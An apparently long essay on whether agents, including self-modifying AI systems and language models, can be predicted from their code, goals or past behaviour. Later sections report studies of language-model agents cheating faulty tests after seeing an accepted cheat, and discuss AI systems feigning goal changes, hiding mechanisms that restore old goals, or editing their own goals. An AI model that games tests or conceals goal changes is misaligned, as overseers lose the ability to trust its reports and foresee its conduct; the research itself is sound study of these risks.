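A forecast can be correct even when publishing it changes how people behave. Suppose 55% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, but she loses one percentage point of the vote for every four points by which the published forecast exceeds 50%. A pollster who publishes 54% will be right, because she will lose exactly one point, whereas publishing 55% would lose her more than that and make the forecast wrong. Scriven discusses a result by the economist Herbert Simon which shows that, under some conditions, there is a forecast that will still be correct after it is published.

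A forecast that stays true once it is published doesn't always exist. Suppose 52% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, but 5% of voters will desert her if a pollster forecasts that she will win. She then gets 47% if the pollster forecasts a win and 52% if the pollster forecasts a loss, so both forecasts are wrong. Simon's method fails here because the voters' response jumps when the forecast crosses 50%, and Scriven thinks that real voters sometimes respond in this way. He adds that the pollster succeeds only by knowing how the electorate intended to vote and how it will react, which the voters don't know. A voter who wanted to prove an exact forecast wrong could do so by repeating the poll, given enough money.

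A forecast stated as a probability can still be wrong if the agent sees it before acting. *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, a blog post on free choice and self-reference, describes a rebel called Bob who takes an action if the forecast gives it a probability below 50% and otherwise refuses. If the forecast is 90%, the true probability is 0%, and if it is 10%, the true probability is 100%. A forecast of 50% is also wrong, because Bob will certainly refuse.

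A predictor can handle a similar program, one that acts against its forecast, by randomizing its answer. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) studies reflective oracles, which are idealized devices that answer questions about the probable output of programs, including programs that consult the oracle. One such program queries the oracle about whether it is more likely to output 1 or 0, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong, but it is allowed to answer at random when the two outputs are equally likely. If it answers 1 or 0 with equal probability, the program outputs 1 half the time, so the forecast of 50% is correct.

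Bob could defeat the 50% forecast because he saw it and then made a definite choice. The program receives only the result of a draw, so its output is as random as the draw. No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle exactly, but one can approximate it ever more closely.

### Two players predicting each other

In many contests, each side tries to predict the other while avoiding being predictable. Foster and Young's *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) proved that in some simple games, perfectly rational players will never learn to predict each other, whatever method they use to learn from past rounds.

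Foster and Young's main example is matching pennies between players A and B. If the prize is a dollar and both players know this, each tosses a fair coin and can correctly forecast the other's probabilities. Foster and Young then replace the dollar with snacks. B buys A an ice-cream cone if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a Coke if A shows heads and B shows tails, and a bag of chips in the opposite case. Each player knows their own tastes but not the other's.

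Suppose that after ten rounds B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will show heads next. If B shows heads, she has a 12.7% chance of having to buy a cone and an 87.3% chance of eating chips. If she shows tails, she has a 12.7% chance of drinking a coke and an 87.3% chance of having to buy a milkshake. A perfectly rational player always chooses the better option, however small the difference, and randomizes only if the two are equally good.

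An exact tie is almost impossible. The value B places on each snack was fixed before the game began and could have been anything in a continuous range. After ten rounds, only a finite number of histories are possible, so her way of learning can produce only a finite number of forecasts. The chance that her tastes exactly balance any of them is zero. The same holds for A and for every later round, so neither player ever randomizes, at least if each thinks only about the current round.

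Suppose both players forecast well. Each is about to make a definite choice, so each must be nearly certain of what the other will do. If A is going to show heads, B will show tails to avoid a match. But A would foresee this and show tails too, and B would then prefer heads. No pair of choices suits both players, so at least one of them must be making a bad forecast in every round.

This is a deeper failure than being unable to predict Anna's next coin. The matcher knew that Anna's probability of heads was 50%, whereas B may forecast 12.7% when the true probability is zero or one. Foster and Young count a player as learning to predict if the average squared gap between the forecast and true probabilities shrinks to zero over time. This definition allows occasional mistakes, but the players still don't meet it.

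The full theorem also covers players who think about future rounds. This makes the proof much harder, because they could respond to each other's past moves in complicated ways. The theorem applies to two-player games in which one side wins what the other loses and every equilibrium gives each action some probability. Small random amounts are added to each player's payoffs, drawn once and known only to that player. If these amounts are small enough and the players learn only from each other's actions, then for almost all payoffs at least one player is certain never to learn to predict the other's behaviour. Play also fails to come close to an equilibrium.

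The theorem depends on perfect rationality. A perfectly rational player always takes the best action, even when it is better by only a fraction of a cent, and this rules out always tossing a fair coin. If the random amounts are at most one cent and the prize is a dollar, a player who does always toss a fair coin loses no more than a cent per round on average, whatever the opponent does. Many real players would accept that loss, and their probabilities would be easy to forecast.

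Under other assumptions, rational players can learn to predict each other. The economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that they will do so if each starts by giving some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. Broad sets of strategies for which this works are hard to find, because the best reply to a set of strategies often lies outside it. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to construct a set that contains every computable strategy and the best replies that the players need.

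Wyeth and colleagues' result is consistent with Foster and Young's. When players always choose the best reply to their beliefs, it covers repeated games with known payoffs. In unknown games, the players use Thompson sampling. They pick one hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and act as if it were true, so they randomize without needing an exact tie.

Foster and Young also point out that only the players have to predict badly. An outside observer may still see regular averages, such as a stable share of heads, while the players keep misjudging the next round.

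### A contest between programs

Foster and Young's players can do unlimited computation, whereas Hibbard's *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* considers programs with limited computing time. In each round an "evader" outputs 0 or 1 while a predictor tries to guess which, and both can take earlier rounds into account. The predictor wins if it guesses correctly, so this is matching pennies again.

Hibbard proves that for any computable limit on running time, there is a predictor that eventually guesses every move of any evader that stays within the limit. It works by trying every possible opponent:

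1. It lists all evader programs up to a certain length, and allows longer programs and more running time in each round.
2. It runs them against the record of its own past guesses, and discards any whose output doesn't match what the real evader has done.
3. It guesses whatever the first remaining program on the list would do next.

The predictor discards each wrong program after its first mistake, and only a finite number of programs come before the real evader's on the list, so the errors eventually stop. An evader can run the same kind of search over predictor programs and output the opposite of the guess it expects, and it will eventually escape every predictor that stays within the limit.

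The predictor and the evader cannot both stay within the computation limit. If they did and played each other, both would eventually win every round, which is impossible. Lewis and Richardson described this situation, in which each side can beat any opponent with a fixed limit, but only by using more computation than that opponent.

The search is far too slow to use. By round 100, the predictor would have to try every binary program of up to 100 digits, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs. Hibbard therefore ran experiments with simpler programs, which recorded their opponent's past behaviour in lookup tables. The two sides normally started with tables of the same size. A side's table grew when it won a round and shrank when it lost, and both sides made occasional random choices. Over a broad range of settings, one side eventually took all the computing resources and kept them.

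Hibbard takes this as evidence that the contest is an unstable arms race even for modest programs. But the set-up favours that result, because every win earns a program a bigger table, so a small lead tends to grow. A smaller machine can also win, as Shannon's did against Hagelbarger's at matching pennies. Hibbard notes that in the real world the quality of an algorithm is often an important resource.

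When Hibbard made random choices more frequent, neither side could keep all the resources. An evader that is losing the race can go further and choose every digit by flipping a truly random fair coin, which wins half the rounds against any predictor. A pseudorandom generator does not guarantee this against a predictor with enough computing power.

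## Changing oneself: does it make an agent harder to predict?

The programs in Hibbard's contest updated their lookup tables as they played, but never changed the rules for using those tables. An agent that can also rewrite its rules seems much harder to predict, because its past behaviour may have come from a program it no longer runs.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) defined this kind of change formally in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, and Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) adopted their definition in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*. The agent acts, the environment returns an observation, and the agent's policy chooses the next action based on everything that has happened so far. Normally the same policy chooses every action. For a self-modifying agent, each action has two parts: something it does in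 the world, and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. The agent can stay as it is by naming its current policy.

A policy's name might be the text of a program. The agent cannot choose from all possible policies, because there are always more policies than names, since each policy is a rule for choosing actions and actions now include names.

By this definition, a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock has modified itself, but a program that learns from experience has not, as long as its way of learning stays the same. What counts as self-modification is partly a matter of choice. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski counts an agent's memory as part of what it observes, so in that model an agent that edits its memory changes its input but not its policy.

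### A program that rewrites itself is still one program

Suppose Carl is a program that alternates between heads and tails for 100 rounds and then replaces itself with a program that always shows tails. A matcher who has studied only the first 100 rounds will bet on heads in round 101 and lose, but one who has Carl's original code will bet on tails and win, because that code contains the new program and the instruction to switch to it.

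The same method works for any self-modifying program that doesn't use randomness:

1. Run the original program to get its first action and the name of the next program.
2. Give that next program the agent's first observation, to get the second action and the name of the program after it.
3. Continue in the same way for as long as necessary.

These steps are a fixed rule that determines what the agent does from what it has observed. So every self-modifying agent behaves identically to some agent that never modifies itself. In Everitt and colleagues' model, the first policy and the environment's probabilities together determine the probability of every possible history, including later policy changes. The paper also defines an "ignorant" forecast, which assumes that the first policy will make every choice. Someone would make this mistake if they worked out how a program responds to each situation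 but overlooked that one of its responses is to replace itself.

To predict an agent's behaviour as it rewrites itself, a predictor needs the agent's original code, all its inputs and enough computing power. An agent can make itself unpredictable to a predictor who lacks any of these.

Most predictors don't have an agent's code, so they extrapolate from its past behaviour. But a fixed program with the instruction "alternate for 100 rounds, then always show tails" would have surprised the matcher just as much as Carl did. A record of behaviour can't rule out a hidden instruction, whether or not it involves a rewrite. Rewriting mostly adds a practical problem, because a developer who spends a month testing a program learns about the version they tested, and the results become less relevant with each rewrite.

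If a program rewrites itself according to a message or a thermometer reading, a predictor who hasn't seen that input can't tell which program comes next, even if nothing in the agent is random. If the new version runs on more or faster machines, the predictor needs more computing power too. If a rewrite makes the agent more skilful, people who could once work out its moves unaided may no longer be able to, as Vinge's Principle implies.

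An agent can also change itself at random. Suppose that after round 100 Carl tosses a fair coin and becomes either a program that always shows heads or one that always shows tails. A matcher with the code has an even chance of winning round 101, but that round reveals which program Carl has become, so the matcher wins every later round. The change adds only the unpredictability of the coin toss, and Carl has to keep the result secret, as with any other random draw. An agent that redraws its policy at random before every action is playing a mixed strategy.

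### Why an agent might keep its goals

An agent that can change itself may not want to, or may want only certain changes. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007) asked whether self-improving systems would be predictable, and argued that self-improvement pushes them towards a single design, the rational agent of economic theory.

*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) applies this to goals, using a chess program as an example. A better algorithm would help the program in every future game, so it has a strong reason to improve its algorithms. But if it no longer had chess as its goal, it would play less chess, which is a bad result by its present goal. It therefore has a reason to protect that goal, and to study itself closely before making any change that might alter the goal by accident.

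If Omohundro is right, we can still use an agent's goals to predict what it will achieve after it modifies itself. If the friend driving to the airport learns a new way of choosing routes, the visitor will be even worse at guessing the turns but can still predict that they will reach the airport.

Everitt and colleagues tested the argument on three kinds of agent. One kind judges each possible future by the goals it will have by then. In their example, a chess program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it change its own goal by typing a command. It should switch to a goal that every outcome satisfies completely, after which it has no reason to play well. Another kind ignores how a modification would affect its later choices, so it is indifferent between a harmless change and a ruinous one and may wreck itself by accident.

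The third kind of agent foresees the effects of its modifications and judges them by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy it adopts will do as well, by the original goals, as the policy it started with. A similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) applies only if the agent modifies itself solely when it expects a definite gain, while the later theorem by Everitt and colleagues also covers agents that choose freely between equally good options. Their theorem guarantees the quality of the agent's choices, but the choices themselves can still change. For instance, a later version of the agent may switch from one chess opening to another that is equally good.

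Self-modification could even make such an agent easier to predict. Designers sometimes make a learning agent act at random a small fraction of the time, so that it discovers options it would otherwise miss. This usually lowers its expected score, and Everitt and colleagues warn that the agent may therefore remove the randomness, which would also remove the limit that randomness puts on how accurately anyone can predict its actions.

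The theorem rests on four premises:

- The agent foresees how a modification will affect its later choices.
- It judges the results by its present goals.
- It always picks the best available option.
- Its modifications don't affect what it observes, so nobody else can react to them.

Anyone who expects a capable agent to change its goals has to reject at least one of these.

### Approving a smarter successor

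An agent's modifications to itself are hardest to foresee the effects of when they make it more intelligent. Vinge's Principle implies that the agent must approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection. Deep Blue's programmers faced a mild version of it, and let the program play Kasparov because they knew it searched for winning positions.

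Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, in some formal system, that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same system. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one, so it needs a general principle that whatever the system proves safe is safe. But the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a consistent system of the usual kind can prove "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. The agent can therefore approve only a successor that reasons in a weaker system, and each generation's system will be weaker than the last.

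*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (Perrier, 2026) cites work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on this obstacle and on an opposite failure, the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point and trusts its successors completely. Today's version doesn't press it, because it can prove that tomorrow's version will make sure the button gets pressed. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

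An agent that demanded full proof might refuse to improve itself, which would keep it easy to predict. An agent that accepted tests or a high probability instead could improve itself, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that its goals survive. If it approves successors because they share its goals, outsiders, much like the agent itself, can forecast what a successor will try to achieve, but only as confidently as they trust the agent's check.

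### Making values permanent

Some researchers go further than Omohundro and think self-modification could make an agent's values more stable than any person's have ever been. People can change their preferences only clumsily, for example by finding new friends or meditating. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, predicts that people will eventually be able to choose their beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might then choose to be certain of their faith whatever the evidence, and a political extremist might choose an irrevocable preference for one party. Someone whose preference includes a wish to keep it also has a reason not to change it.

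An agent that did this would be hard to predict before the change and easy to predict afterwards. The essay uses a roulette wheel to make a similar point about society. The wheel is unpredictable while it spins, but the ball always comes to rest in one slot.

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how an AI system could keep its values for millions of years. Preventing accidental damage to the stored information is the easy part. Suppose each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of corruption and the copies fail independently. If the system uses the majority value, the chance of an error is about 1 in 3,400 with three copies and about 1 in 100,000 with five. The system can also store the copies in different places so that a local disaster doesn't destroy them all.

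It is harder to keep an AI system's values from changing as it learns. If the system stored its goals separately from its knowledge, it could learn new facts without changing its goals. But people seem to store their values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AI systems do the same, new experience might shift their values. The paper suggests running an unaltered copy of the original system to judge difficult cases, resetting systems often, and taking a majority vote among copies with different experiences. As a last resort, an institution could forbid any reasoning that might change its values, even if this ended philosophy.

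The paper concludes that an institution could more likely than not eliminate internal drift if it wanted to, but acknowledges that its analysis cannot identify and rule out every possible source. This conclusion assumes that the system can either keep its values separate from what it learns or recognize when they have changed and restore them. A majority vote among copies of the system helps only if the copies drift in different directions. If the same discovery leads every copy to the same new view, the vote will confirm the change.

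Long-term stability also requires an agent to be safe from its competitors. One reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the 2025 essay, asked what would happen if several immortal agents with conflicting values fought one another. The reader expected natural selection to take over, leaving the future no more settled than the course of evolution. The essay's answer is that one group might dominate the world, or that defence might become so much easier than attack that nobody could dislodge anyone else.

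Stable values wouldn't make every action predictable. An agent that always favours the same party may still vote for a different candidate each time, so a forecaster has to know who the party has nominated.

### Small errors that grow

Probably no real agent always picks the best option, so Tětek and colleagues studied agents that come close. Such an agent's expected total value is at most a small amount *ε* below the best it could achieve. The agent also discounts the future, so each step counts *γ* times as much as the one before, where *γ* is a fraction.

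Suppose the agent can earn up to 1 per step and *γ* is 0.99. The most it can earn in total, valued from the first step, is 100. Now suppose it earns 1 at each of the first 459 steps and then turns itself into a policy that never earns anything again. Valued from the first step, this plan loses slightly less than 1 out of 100, because the steps without reward are so far off. An agent with an *ε* of 1 might accept it. But the same plan loses about 10 when valued from step 231, and the full 100 when valued from step 460.

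Tětek and colleagues prove that the expected loss, valued from step *t*, is at most *ε*/*γ*^(*t*−1). This bound grows exponentially with time, up to the most an agent could lose, and it grows faster with heavier discounting. Examples like this one come close to reaching it.

Other kinds of mistakes don't build up in this way. If an agent optimizes perfectly but has slightly wrong goals or beliefs, or discounts the future slightly too much, the ability to modify itself doesn't increase its greatest possible loss. It keeps doing what its nearly correct goals recommend and sees no reason to make itself worse. In the same setting, an agent that misjudges the value of each step by up to 0.01 will lose at most 2 out of 100, measured from any step.

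These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent will deteriorate. A fixed program with a timer could also work for 459 steps and then stop. Their contrast with agents that can't modify themselves depends on requiring the fixed agent to meet the limit *ε* in every situation, but the self-modifying agent only at the start. This difference may be reasonable, since a different policy makes the self-modifying agent's later choices, but it means the danger comes from checking an agent only once.

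The result weakens the case for forecasting an agent's behaviour from its goals. Someone who knew that the agent wanted to earn as much as possible, and had watched it do so for 459 steps, would be completely wrong about step 460, but someone who had followed its code would not.

### Drift and strategic change

An agent's goals can also change a lot through revisions that each look harmless. If each of 1,000 revisions altered a random 0.1% of the agent's decisions, only about 37% of its decisions would never have been altered. But if the agent compared each version only with the previous one, it would find them 99.9% alike every time.

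An agent's goals can reverse even when it approves of every step. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), describes one AI system that wants only paperclips and another that wants only thumbtacks. To make an alliance binding, both change their goals to value paperclips and thumbtacks equally. They then meet a more powerful system that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their new goals, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, and so the system that first wanted only paperclips voluntarily adopts a goal that opposes them.

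It could have prevented this by accepting only changes that also served its original goal. But the thumbtack system has less reason to trust an ally that still judges changes by its old goal.

The alliance shows why an agent might change its goals for strategic reasons. Miller and colleagues argue that changing a goal can serve the old goal better than just acting differently, because other agents may respond to the goal itself. Suppose an AI system promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Once she has helped, paying her no longer serves its goal, and Alice can foresee this. If it visibly changes itself so that it hates breaking promises, she can rely on the reward and will help. Omohundro had already allowed for a similar exception, in which an agent adds a desire for revenge to make its threats credible.

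An agent can therefore change itself strategically only if other agents matter to its plans and can at least partly see its goals. Everitt and colleagues exclude such change from their theorem by assuming that the agent's observations don't depend on its modifications. Miller and colleagues expect an AI system far more powerful than everyone around it to have little reason to change, since it wouldn't care how others reacted.

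They grant that if an agent can change its goals, past observations are a poorer guide to its present ones. But they add that others could partly predict the changes, because the agent makes them to influence how others treat it. A predictor who knows whom the agent has to impress can guess what sort of goal it will adopt. Under extreme competition, they suggest, very different systems might end up with almost the same goals, so a predictor would need to know less about where each one started. An agent could also pretend to change, or hide a mechanism that later restores its old goal, and its promise to Alice would then be misleading evidence.

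### Editing the standard of sameness

Perrier raises the more radical possibility that a self-modifying agent might change the standards by which anyone could call it the same agent. Suppose a program keeps a list of the commitments that define it and checks every new version against the list. The check can show whether a new version still has those commitments as long as updates leave the list alone, but if they can rewrite the list too, every version can pass, however much the program has changed.

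Perrier describes this algebraically, with one operator that updates the agent, another that distinguishes its parts, and a third that builds its picture of itself. A standard of identity survives an update if applying the standard and then updating gives the same result as doing them in the opposite order. Perrier proves that if updates interfere with the way the agent distinguishes its parts, they normally interfere with its picture of itself too. Such an agent generally has no standard of identity that survives all its operations, and Perrier concludes that its values and commitments also become uncertain.

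If that is right, forecasts based on an agent's character lose their basis, because they assume that the agent who acts tomorrow is in the relevant sense the one who acted yesterday. But the algebra only limits which standards can survive. To conclude that none does, Perrier must also assume that the agent's updates can change every part of it. This isn't true of existing systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI system that rewrites its own code, can change only part of the way it evaluates itself.

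An agent that can edit everything about itself may still not want to. Omohundro's chess program could rewrite its list of commitments, but it has a reason not to if the new list would lead to less chess. Perrier's argument therefore doesn't show that an agent will change beyond recognition unless one of the premises that protect its goals also fails.

Even then, in Perrier's model, anyone who knows the agent's starting state and the operator behind each update can predict every later state by applying the operators in order, without deciding whether the result is still the same agent. A lender who has only the agent's repayment record does have to decide this, because the record is evidence about the next loan only if the borrower is still, in the ways that matter, the agent that repaid the earlier ones.

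## Forecasts from character

A lender who trusts a borrower because of past repayments reasons in two steps. The repayments suggest the borrower is honest and careful with money, and those qualities suggest the borrower will repay the next loan, even if it is larger or falls due in a bad year.

### Hume on motives and actions

The philosopher David Hume, in *Of Liberty and Necessity*, a section of his first *Enquiry* (1748), describes the same two steps. We work out people's motives from their actions, expressions and gestures, and then use those motives to interpret what they do. Hume thinks everyone reasons like this constantly, whatever they say about free will. For example, a prisoner who wants to escape would rather try to break through the stone and iron of the cell than try to persuade a jailer known to be inflexible.

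In another example, a rich and honest friend visits Hume at home. Hume is as sure that the friend won't stab him to steal his silver inkstand as he is that the house, which is new and solidly built, won't fall down. He grants that the friend might suddenly go mad, but an earthquake might also strike, so forecasts about people and buildings are open to the same sort of doubt.

People sometimes act out of character. Hume suggests that an obliging person who gives a peevish answer may have a toothache or have missed dinner. He compares this to a clock that stops because of a grain of dust, which a clockmaker would find but a peasant would not. He admits that some people follow no fixed rule, but thinks even their conduct may have steady causes, as the weather does. This defends the idea that actions have causes better than it defends the forecasts, because a visitor who doesn't know about the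 toothache will still be surprised by the answer.

Hume also considers people who act oddly to prove that they are free. He replies that their motive is then the wish to prove it, and that a spectator who knew them well enough could take that into account. Similarly, Scriven's contrapredictive agent may falsify a forecast of what it will choose, but doing so is what one would expect from its character.

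Changing one's character is a more effective way to defeat forecasts based on past behaviour. Hume holds that crimes count against a person only as evidence of bad principles, so they stop counting once the person has truly reformed. He was writing about blame, but a person's record also loses its value for forecasts once their character has changed.

### One occasion and many

Hume assumed that people's characters show in their conduct. In the 1920s, psychologists began to measure how far this is true, usually by calculating a correlation. For example, the correlation between how much children talk at meals and how much they talk at play is close to 1 if those who talk most at meals also talk most at play, and close to 0 if knowing how much a child talks at meals doesn't help predict how much the child talks at play.

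Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, describes an early study in which Theodore Newcomb kept daily records of 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp to see how consistently outgoing or withdrawn each boy was. Newcomb was shocked to find that the average correlation between situations was about 0.14. Mischel's 1968 book reviewed several such studies, and Fleeson, in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, reports that the correlations in the book were no higher than about 0.3 to 0.4.

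A correlation of 0.3 is weak. Suppose one of two people talks more at a party. If talkativeness follows a bell curve, that person has about a 60% chance of also talking more at a seminar, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Newcomb's correlation of 0.14 would make it 54%.

The psychologist Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single occasions were the wrong thing to measure, because moods and accidents affect each one. Averages over many occasions are far steadier. In Fleeson's research, people rated their behaviour several times a day for a few weeks. A typical person's behaviour varied more from one occasion to the next than people's averages differed from each other. Yet the correlation between people's averages for one week and their averages for another was around 0.9. A correlation that high would raise the 60% in the party example to 86%.

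The two findings are mathematically consistent. If behaviour on any two occasions correlates at 0.3, the averages of two sets of ten occasions correlate at about 0.81, because temporary influences partly cancel out. With 21 occasions in each set, or three a day for a week, the correlation reaches 0.9.

But one week usually contains much the same mix of work, meals and parties as the next, so Fleeson's result doesn't show that someone's average at work is a good guide to their average at leisure. Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, tested this directly by giving 42 students watches that went off at two random times a day for six weeks, and collecting 3,512 reports of what the students were doing and how they felt. Single reports were seldom consistent between work and recreation, or between company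 and solitude, but the averages mostly were. Average moods were also stable over three weeks, with correlations of about 0.8. However, most of the reports concerned feelings, which Diener and Larsen expected to be steadier than behaviour.

Mischel thinks averaging throws away the most interesting part of a person's character. Two men may be equally aggressive overall, but one bullies people he has power over and is friendly to those above him, while the other does the reverse. Mischel and his colleagues found patterns like this when they observed children at a summer camp for many hours. A child might be among the least aggressive when teased and among the most aggressive when praised, and these differences persisted when the same situations came up again.

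Such a pattern is a small piece of the child's policy. It gives a better forecast than the child's average, as long as someone has already watched the child in that kind of situation. For a new kind of situation, the predictor has to guess which familiar kind the child will see it as resembling.

The evidence therefore supports forecasts of average behaviour, and of conduct in familiar situations, much better than forecasts of a single act in an unfamiliar situation. Hume could be so sure that his friend would leave the inkstand alone partly because almost any rich visitor, with nothing to gain from taking it, would have done the same.

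### What a perfect record leaves open

Psychologists have to work with short records of people who don't always act sensibly. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* removes both problems to see how much uncertainty is left. It considers an agent that always takes the decision with the highest expected value according to its internal model of the world. In the environment where the observer has watched the agent, that model is correct about what each decision leads to, and the observer knows all the probabilities, including how well each decision serves the agent's goal.

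The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of patient, two of which have healthy blood pressure. A cures one of these two kinds and one of the other three. B cures both of them and one of the other three. B therefore cures three patients in five and A cures two, so the system prescribes B.

Now suppose that every patient starts taking a second drug, which makes their blood pressure healthy. This changes nothing for the two kinds of patient whose blood pressure was already healthy. But nobody has seen how A and B work on the other three kinds once their blood pressure is healthy. One model that fits all the data implies that A would cure none of these three kinds and B would cure two, in which case the system should keep prescribing B. Another model fits the data equally well but implies that A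 would cure all three and B none, in which case the system should switch to A.

The observer can't tell which model the system has. Depending on the model, B's cure rate could be anything from 40 percentage points below A's to 80 points above it.

The paper calls an agent weakly predictable in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one decision because it would not be the best choice under any model that fits the observations. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every decision but one. The medical system is neither. It would be both if four of the five kinds of patient had healthy blood pressure to begin with, and B cured all four while A cured none of them. B would then cure at least four patients in five and A at most one, whatever the second drug did for the fifth kind. In general, the more often the agent has met the new conditions, the more the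 observer can rule out.

If the change is unspecified, an observer can't rule out any decision. Suppose the system moves to another hospital and learns only that something there affects patients' blood pressure differently. It has to form its own view of what has changed, and its decisions at the old hospital don't reveal what that view will be. More data from the old hospital would not help. The paper proves that for any two decisions, one model that fits the entire record makes the first as good as possible and the second as bad as possible, while another model that also fits does the opposite.

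The range of possibilities narrows if the observer has seen the agent in several environments, and widens if the agent is less ideal. If the agent only roughly maximizes value, for example, the observer can't rule out a decision unless it is worse by a clear margin. The agent's goal may also differ slightly from the one the observer measures. Suppose the medical system uses its own definition of health, which agrees with the doctors' definition at least 90% of the time when the doctors consider a patient healthy. B's advantage by the system's definition could then be anywhere from −64 to +82 points. If the two definitions might be unrelated, the observer can infer nothing about what the system will do after the change.

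Some traits cannot be inferred from an agent's record of behaviour. By one common definition, a decision is fair to someone if they would have fared equally well as a member of a different group. The paper proves that any record of behaviour is compatible both with an agent that believes its decisions are fair in this sense and with one that believes they are far from fair.

These are limits on what an observer can prove, but a forecaster may still make a good guess. A pharmacologist might find the second model of the treatments far-fetched and say that the system will probably stay with B. But that forecast depends on an assumption about the system's beliefs that its behaviour alone doesn't support. We constantly make similar assumptions about other people, and these usually work because people are so alike. Hume thought that anyone who wanted to understand the Greeks and Romans should study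 the French and English. It is less clear what one should study to understand an AI system with an unfamiliar design.

### Language models in company

Research on character is easier with AI systems in one way, because an experimenter can put thousands of copies of the same agent into slightly different situations. Smolin and Wilder found some evidence of stable dispositions in capable language models, but they only compared answers to closely related questions.

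Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, instead changed who the agents worked with. The agents received programming problems that each included a wrong test, which correct code would fail. They were told not to cheat the tests and to report any task they could not complete as specified. Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone.

Vaid then put agents running on the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions. Agents cheated 94% of the time when they could see that a teammate had cheated and that the automatic check had accepted the result, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The model's weights were the same throughout, and the instructions always included the rule against cheating.

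The teammate's example explains only part of the difference between 7% and 94%. The team instructions also included a sentence saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. In a later experiment, the cheating rate was 44% when the record contained no accepted cheat and 96% when it contained one. Two other models also cheated more after seeing a single accepted cheat. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 9% to 86%, and GPT-5.6 Terra's rose from 17% to 58%.

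Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. A forecast of its behaviour in a team based on its behaviour when working alone would have been right every time. However, Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good behaviour in one set-up may not carry over to another.

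The effect continued within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figure was 39%. An agent could apparently change its conduct a great deal by choosing what to keep in its memory, without altering its weights or instructions.

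A forecaster who had treated the 7% as a fixed trait would have been badly wrong about the teams. But the agents still followed a consistent pattern, like the one Mischel found in the children. They obeyed the rule in some situations and broke it in others, and this held across hundreds of agents.

Vaid suggests that they treated acceptance as permission. This is supported by a drop in cheating from 96% to 68% when a line stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Those that still cheated may have been copying a method that they could see worked. Either way, testing agents only on their own could not have revealed the pattern. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the figures don't show how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

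### Which changes do the damage

Forecasts from character can rest on an agent's habits or on its goals. The driver of the cash van usually takes the 20-minute route and wants the cash to reach the bank. A forecaster can use the habit to predict that the van will take that route today, and the goal to predict that the cash will arrive.

If the driver starts choosing among all four routes at random, the first forecast is often wrong, but the second is as good as before because the driver randomizes only among actions that serve the goal. Similarly, the behaviour of Fleeson's participants varied a lot from hour to hour, while their weekly averages hardly changed.

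Randomness without such limits could go undetected in an agent's record. Suppose that on each visit, Hume's friend had a 1 in 1,000 chance of stealing the inkstand. The chance of no theft in the first 100 visits would be 90%, but the chance of at least one theft over 1,000 visits would be 63%. Someone who valued the friendship would have no reason to act like this, so a forecaster can normally assume that an agent's randomizing stays within the limits its goals set.

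If the driver switches to sending the cash by train, years of observations of the van become useless, but a forecaster can still expect the driver to try to get the cash to the bank. The cash is less certain to arrive than before, because the driver may be wrong about the trains.

The worst case for the forecaster is that the driver decides to steal the cash. There is then no reason to expect the cash to reach the bank, or to expect the van on its usual route, since the driver took that route to deliver the cash. The driver may keep to the route for a while to avoid attracting attention, in which case the record looks the same as ever until the day of the theft. The record is still good evidence of what the driver is able to do, such as find the way through the city, but not of what the driver will use that ability for.

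A forecaster may think such a change unlikely, since agents often have reasons to protect their goals. But years of reliable deliveries can't rule it out, just as 100 rounds of alternating coins couldn't rule out Carl's switch to tails.

### Aims that suit almost any goal

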